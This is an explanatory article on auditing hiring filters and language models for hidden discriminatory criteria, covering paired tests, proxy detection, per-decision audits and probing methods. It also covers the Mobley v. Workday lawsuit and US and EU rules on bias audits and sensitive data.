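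Auditors learn more from scores than from verdicts. If a name lowers an applicant's score by 2 points, the verdict changes only for people within 2 points of the cut-off, but an auditor who can see the scores will notice the deduction in every pair of applications that differ only in the name. An auditor who sees only verdicts can use borderline applications to make reversals more likely, though the reversal rate will then be higher than among ordinary applicants. The test does not show which of the two verdicts was right.

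### Why a test on names can come out clean

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and half of each group are qualified. Of the women, 100 went to a women's college, and 50 of those are qualified. The filter is not given applicants' names. It passes every qualified applicant except 20 of those 50 women, whom it rejects because of their college.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs differing only in the name | No reversals |
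| Pass rates | 50% of men, 48% of women |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 100% of men, 96% of women |
| 1,000 pairs differing only in the college | 200 reversals, all against the women's college |

The name test shows no difference because the name has no effect on this filter. Comparing pass rates doesn't help either, since two groups of this size would often differ by 2 points by chance even if they were treated equally. Only a test that changes the college reveals the criterion, and the auditor has to think of running it.

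Tests of real language models have given equally misleading results. One model favoured Black names but marked down African American English. An auditor can change several cues together, so that the name, college, clubs and phrasing all suggest the same group. This measures their combined effect more realistically, but the auditor also needs to test each cue separately to find out which ones matter.

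### An audit of every decision

The audit that Barach published in August 2026 applies a paired test to each decision a filter has made. The auditor lists the protected attributes and known proxies, changes them to the favoured group's values, and runs the case again. If s(x) is the original score and s(x₀) the new one, the shift is

Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x₀)

An applicant counts as harmed if the filter rejected their original application but passes the altered version. The audit requires two runs per decision and no access to the filter's code.

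In the census data, changing the listed attributes altered 8% of 14,653 decisions. Only 0.9%, about 130 people, went from rejection to pass. The other 7% went from pass to rejection, which is surprising if the new values were the favoured ones. One possible reason is that Barach counted being over 40 as a disadvantage, although older workers tend to earn more.

Barach then ranked the decisions by the size of the shift. The probability that a changed decision ranked above an unchanged one was 0.963, compared with 0.672 when the ranking used only whether the applicant belonged to a disadvantaged group. Reviewing the top 5% of decisions found 55% of the harmed applicants, compared with 6% when the same share was selected by group membership.

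These results are less impressive than they look, because the same two scores define harm and produce the ranking. An auditor who has both scores can list the 130 harmed applicants and review all their files, which make up less than 1% of the total. The figures also don't measure harm from attributes missing from the auditor's list.

An earlier version of the audit ranked decisions by how large a share of the explanation came from protected features. It scored 0.265, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Sex may have a large influence on an application that would be rejected anyway, while a much smaller influence can decide a case near the cut-off.

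The written explanations were also incomplete. In Barach's example, one person's score rose from 28 to 66 when the listed attributes changed, but the explanation attributed only 21.5 points to sex, age and race. The explanation came from a weighted sum that approximates the filter, so it described the real change poorly.

Reversing every altered decision raised the ratio for women from 0.08 to 0.45 and for non-white people from 0.39 to 0.58, both still well below 0.8. The audit had left education and working hours alone as legitimate qualifications, and both correlate with the protected attributes. Barach also built the filters and gave them the protected attributes directly, which makes the attributes' influence much easier to find than it would be in a vendor's product.

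### Predicting groups from scores, and rules from outputs

An auditor who can't run the filter may still be able to predict people's group from their scores. In the club example, guessing group A for everyone with the higher score and group B for everyone else is right 80% of the time, even though the filter had no record of group membership. The method works for any recorded property, including the browser an applicant used. The auditor needs the scores and that property for a sample of people, but none of the filter's features.

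Being able to predict a person's group from the verdict doesn't prove unfairness, since the groups may differ in qualifications. The auditor should therefore repeat the test among equally qualified people. The method also overlooks criteria that affect few people. In the women's-college example, guessing sex from the verdict is right only 51% of the time.

An auditor can also collect many cases with the filter's verdicts, fit a simple, readable rule to them, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum, and check on new cases how often the rule gives the same answer as the filter. This requires the inputs as well as the outputs. A rule can match the filter closely and still miss a hidden criterion. In the women's-college example, the rule "pass everyone who is qualified" matches the filter on 99% of applicants and doesn't mention colleges.

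The auditor should look at the remaining 1%, the 20 people for whom the rule and the filter give different results. All of them are qualified graduates of women's colleges, and someone who read their files might notice what they have in common. A complicated filter will differ from the rule on many other people too, which would make the pattern harder to see.

### Logical explanations of single decisions

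An investigator who has the complete model can sometimes prove which features were enough to produce a decision. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) did this with a simplified version of the German credit data and a small neural network that used ten yes-or-no features.

The procedure starts with all of an applicant's known features and removes them one at a time. After each removal, a logic solver checks whether any values of the removed features could change the decision. If so, the procedure puts the last feature back. For an applicant called Hawa, it removed six features, including sex, and kept four: her age, her account balance, the length of her last loan and the purpose of the new one. Anyone who shares those four values gets the same decision from this model.

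The model rated another applicant, a man named Yahya, a good risk. The explanation for his rating consists of his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, the purpose of the new loan (a car) and his marital status (single). Changing only his sex would not change the rating, so a paired test would find no discrimination. But the data contain no single women borrowing for a car, so every real applicant who fits the explanation is a man. Sonna and Grastien count this as proxy discrimination.

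They also prove that, whenever a proxy of this kind exists, two filters can agree on every real applicant even if only one passes a test that changes only the protected attribute. The filters differ only on combinations of attributes that never occur. Paired tests in general have this weakness, because their results can depend on how a filter treats applicants who don't exist.

The method depends heavily on the facts someone supplies about which people exist. The rule excludes single women who borrow for a car, but single women do buy cars, and Hawa is one such borrower. The rule therefore reflects a gap in the records. A decision can also have several minimal explanations, depending on the order in which the procedure removes features. Sonna and Grastien's definition requires all of them to be discriminatory, but the two give only one for Yahya.

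They conclude that the model treated Yahya fairly after all, because a woman with the same age, savings and loan length, but a different marital status, would also have received a good rating. That conclusion depends on a further judgement about which men and women are equivalent. The work is a proof of concept, and a solver that can handle ten yes-or-no features may not be able to handle a model that reads whole résumés.

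### Looking inside the model

An investigator with access to a model's internals can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict an attribute from the numbers the model calculates while it processes an application. If the probe can distinguish men's applications from women's, the model contains information about sex, but it might not use that information in its decision.

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, the investigator has to remove it and run the application again. Karvonen and Marks edited the directions for race and sex as a remedy, but the edit also works as a test. The gaps nearly disappeared afterward, so the models must have been using something along those directions. The method requires examples of the attribute, and a simple probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

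### Searching without a list

Most of these methods can miss criteria that nobody suspects, because auditors test only the attributes they have thought of. Collier asked for the scores of a white man and a non-white woman because he suspected that the program discriminated by race and sex. Testing names would not have revealed language models' preference for model-written summaries.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe an online shop that learns that users of a certain browser pay little attention to prices, and charges them more. An audit that compared prices by sex and ethnicity might find nothing wrong. They also imagine a company that finds that 90% of the people who drive a particular car model, live in a particular postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin, and few auditors would think to test that combination.

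An investigator can search more widely by deleting each part of an application in turn and recording how the score changes. With 1,000 résumés of 60 lines each, this takes 60,000 extra runs, which is feasible for many filters. The investigator then reads the lines that had the largest effects and looks for what they share. In the women's-college example, the college line would stand out even if no one had suspected it. The method can miss criteria that depend on two lines together, and it works badly for a property such as dialect that runs through the whole text.

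If the data are in a table, a program can search every feature and combination of features for groups of people whom the filter treats differently from otherwise similar people. Such a search can produce many false alarms. Testing 500 irrelevant properties at the usual 5% level produces about 25, and testing all 124,750 pairs of those properties would produce more than 6,000. An investigator should therefore confirm any findings, either by searching only half of the data and checking the results on the other half or by using paired tests.

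A language model can generate candidates for such tests. Arcuschin and colleagues used this approach in an automated search that found a preference for formally worded loan applications. The model can add properties that one auditor would not think of, but only those it can detect in the sample and describe in words. Hu and colleagues also start without a list when they search for the instruction that best explains a dataset, but they examine training data rather than a filter's decisions.

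None of these searches can prove that a filter has no hidden criteria left. When a search finds one, a person still has to decide whether it is a legitimate basis for filtering, because more tests can't settle that.

### Mobley v. Workday

Much of the dispute in the American lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* concerns who may examine a hiring system. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its recruitment software. One feature compares applications with job postings and rates the match from "strong" to "low".

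Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer rejected him. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some rejections allegedly came within hours. The plaintiffs also argue that Morehouse College, which appears on Mobley's résumé, could have indicated his race, a cue that a test on names would miss.

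*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) records allegations that Workday's algorithms learn only from a company's existing employees, and that one of its tools can detect which protected groups an employer disfavours and recommend fewer of their members. Workday disputes the first allegation, denies wrongdoing and says that its customers control hiring decisions. No court has found that its tools discriminate.

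That order, dated 16 May 2025, allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join the age claim. Judge Rita Lin decided only that the allegations were substantial enough to proceed, not that they were true. To establish disparate impact, the plaintiffs will have to show a significant disparity and prove which practice caused it. Comparing pass rates might establish the disparity, but proving causation calls for something closer to a paired test.

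The plaintiffs have had limited success in getting the necessary data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes an order of 29 May 2026 that let Workday withhold its own bias-testing data. Workday had said that attorney-client privilege applied because its lawyers selected the data and the tests were done for legal advice. The judge also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Workday controlled it. Some subpoenaed organisations had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. The court did order Workday to produce certain workforce reports, because Workday uses the same tools for its own hiring.

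Maatman and colleagues, lawyers who write for employers, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests to keep the results privileged. This may make companies more willing to test, since an unfavourable result is less likely to reach an opponent. A company can also mention its testing publicly while outsiders cannot see the results.

On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin allowed the claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that she also allowed an amended disability claim by another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, who alleges that hiring tools can infer illness from proxies such as medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment. The judge dismissed a newly added claim of discrimination against an Asian American applicant and struck the theory that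 Workday is liable as an employer for using the tools in its own hiring. Mobley's claims of disparate impact by race, age and disability had survived earlier rulings. In July, the judge refused to let Workday appeal early her decision that federal age-discrimination law covers job applicants, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The plaintiffs asked for class certification on 14 September. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings. In them, Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched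 on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

These declarations come from people who joined a lawsuit about rejections, so they would describe rejections whether or not the employer used the feature. Comparing employers with and without the feature is a sensible way to look for its effect, but a proper comparison would need all the applicants at both sets of employers. Both motions are due for a hearing on 9 March 2027.

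### Who has to look

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit each year for automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. The audit must report each group's selection rate and the ratios between those rates. It covers sex, race and ethnicity, so it doesn't have to check how a tool treats older or disabled applicants. The audit also can't show which criterion produced a disparity.

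Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement. Mills also reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from citing their reliance on AI as a defence against discrimination claims. This gives employers a reason to examine their tools even where no law requires an audit.

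Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many recruitment tools, to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm people's safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable. The new date for employment systems is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

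Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that on 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact, which looks at unequal results, when they enforce civil rights laws. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, because an executive order can't repeal a statute. In Mobley's case, the court allowed those claims but rejected the claim of intentional discrimination. The order matters especially for learned filters, because their hidden criteria are seldom intentional. Without the agencies' help, applicants have to gather the evidence themselves.

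### Collecting the attribute to check for bias

Comparing groups requires a record of who belongs to each one, and many organisations avoid keeping such records so that nobody can accuse them of using the information. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday said in its filing that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. Older applicants could still do worse than younger ones even if, as Workday told Fortune (2025), its tools are not trained to use or identify protected characteristics. For example, a filter could mark people down for an early graduation date without estimating their age. Checking for such an effect requires the applicants' ages.

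There are good reasons to be cautious about recording applicants' ethnicity or disability. Employers could misuse the records, thieves could steal them, and applicants may reasonably doubt a promise that their answers won't affect the decision. Somebody could also later add the attribute to the training data.

Storing protected data separately reduces the conflict. The filter scores applications without the protected attribute, and an auditor later matches the scores with the protected data. Barach recommends this and insists that the protected data must never return to the scoring system. Separate storage doesn't remove proxies from the filter, but it lets an auditor measure their combined effect.

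Organisations without such records sometimes estimate group membership, as Meta does from surnames and postcodes. Errors in these estimates usually make a gap look smaller. For example, if two equally large groups have pass rates 10 points apart, and the estimate is right for 80% of each group, the measured gap is only 6 points, provided the errors are unrelated to who passes. Paired tests avoid this problem because the auditor invents the applicants, but they can't measure how the filter treated real applicants.

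A recent change in European law allows some audits to use sensitive data. Data-protection law forbids organisations to process information about ethnicity, health, religion and certain other matters unless an exception applies. The new Article 4a of the AI Act, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows providers of high-risk systems to process such information exceptionally, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. Providers must also safeguard people's rights.

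The Commission had proposed extending this exception to the providers and users of all AI systems and models, according to a Council of the EU document. In January 2026, the EU's data-protection authorities recommended limiting processing under the exception to what is strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reports, and lawmakers restored that standard. Age and sex are not among the specially protected categories, so a European employer can check for bias by age or sex under the ordinary data-protection rules, without relying on Article 4a.
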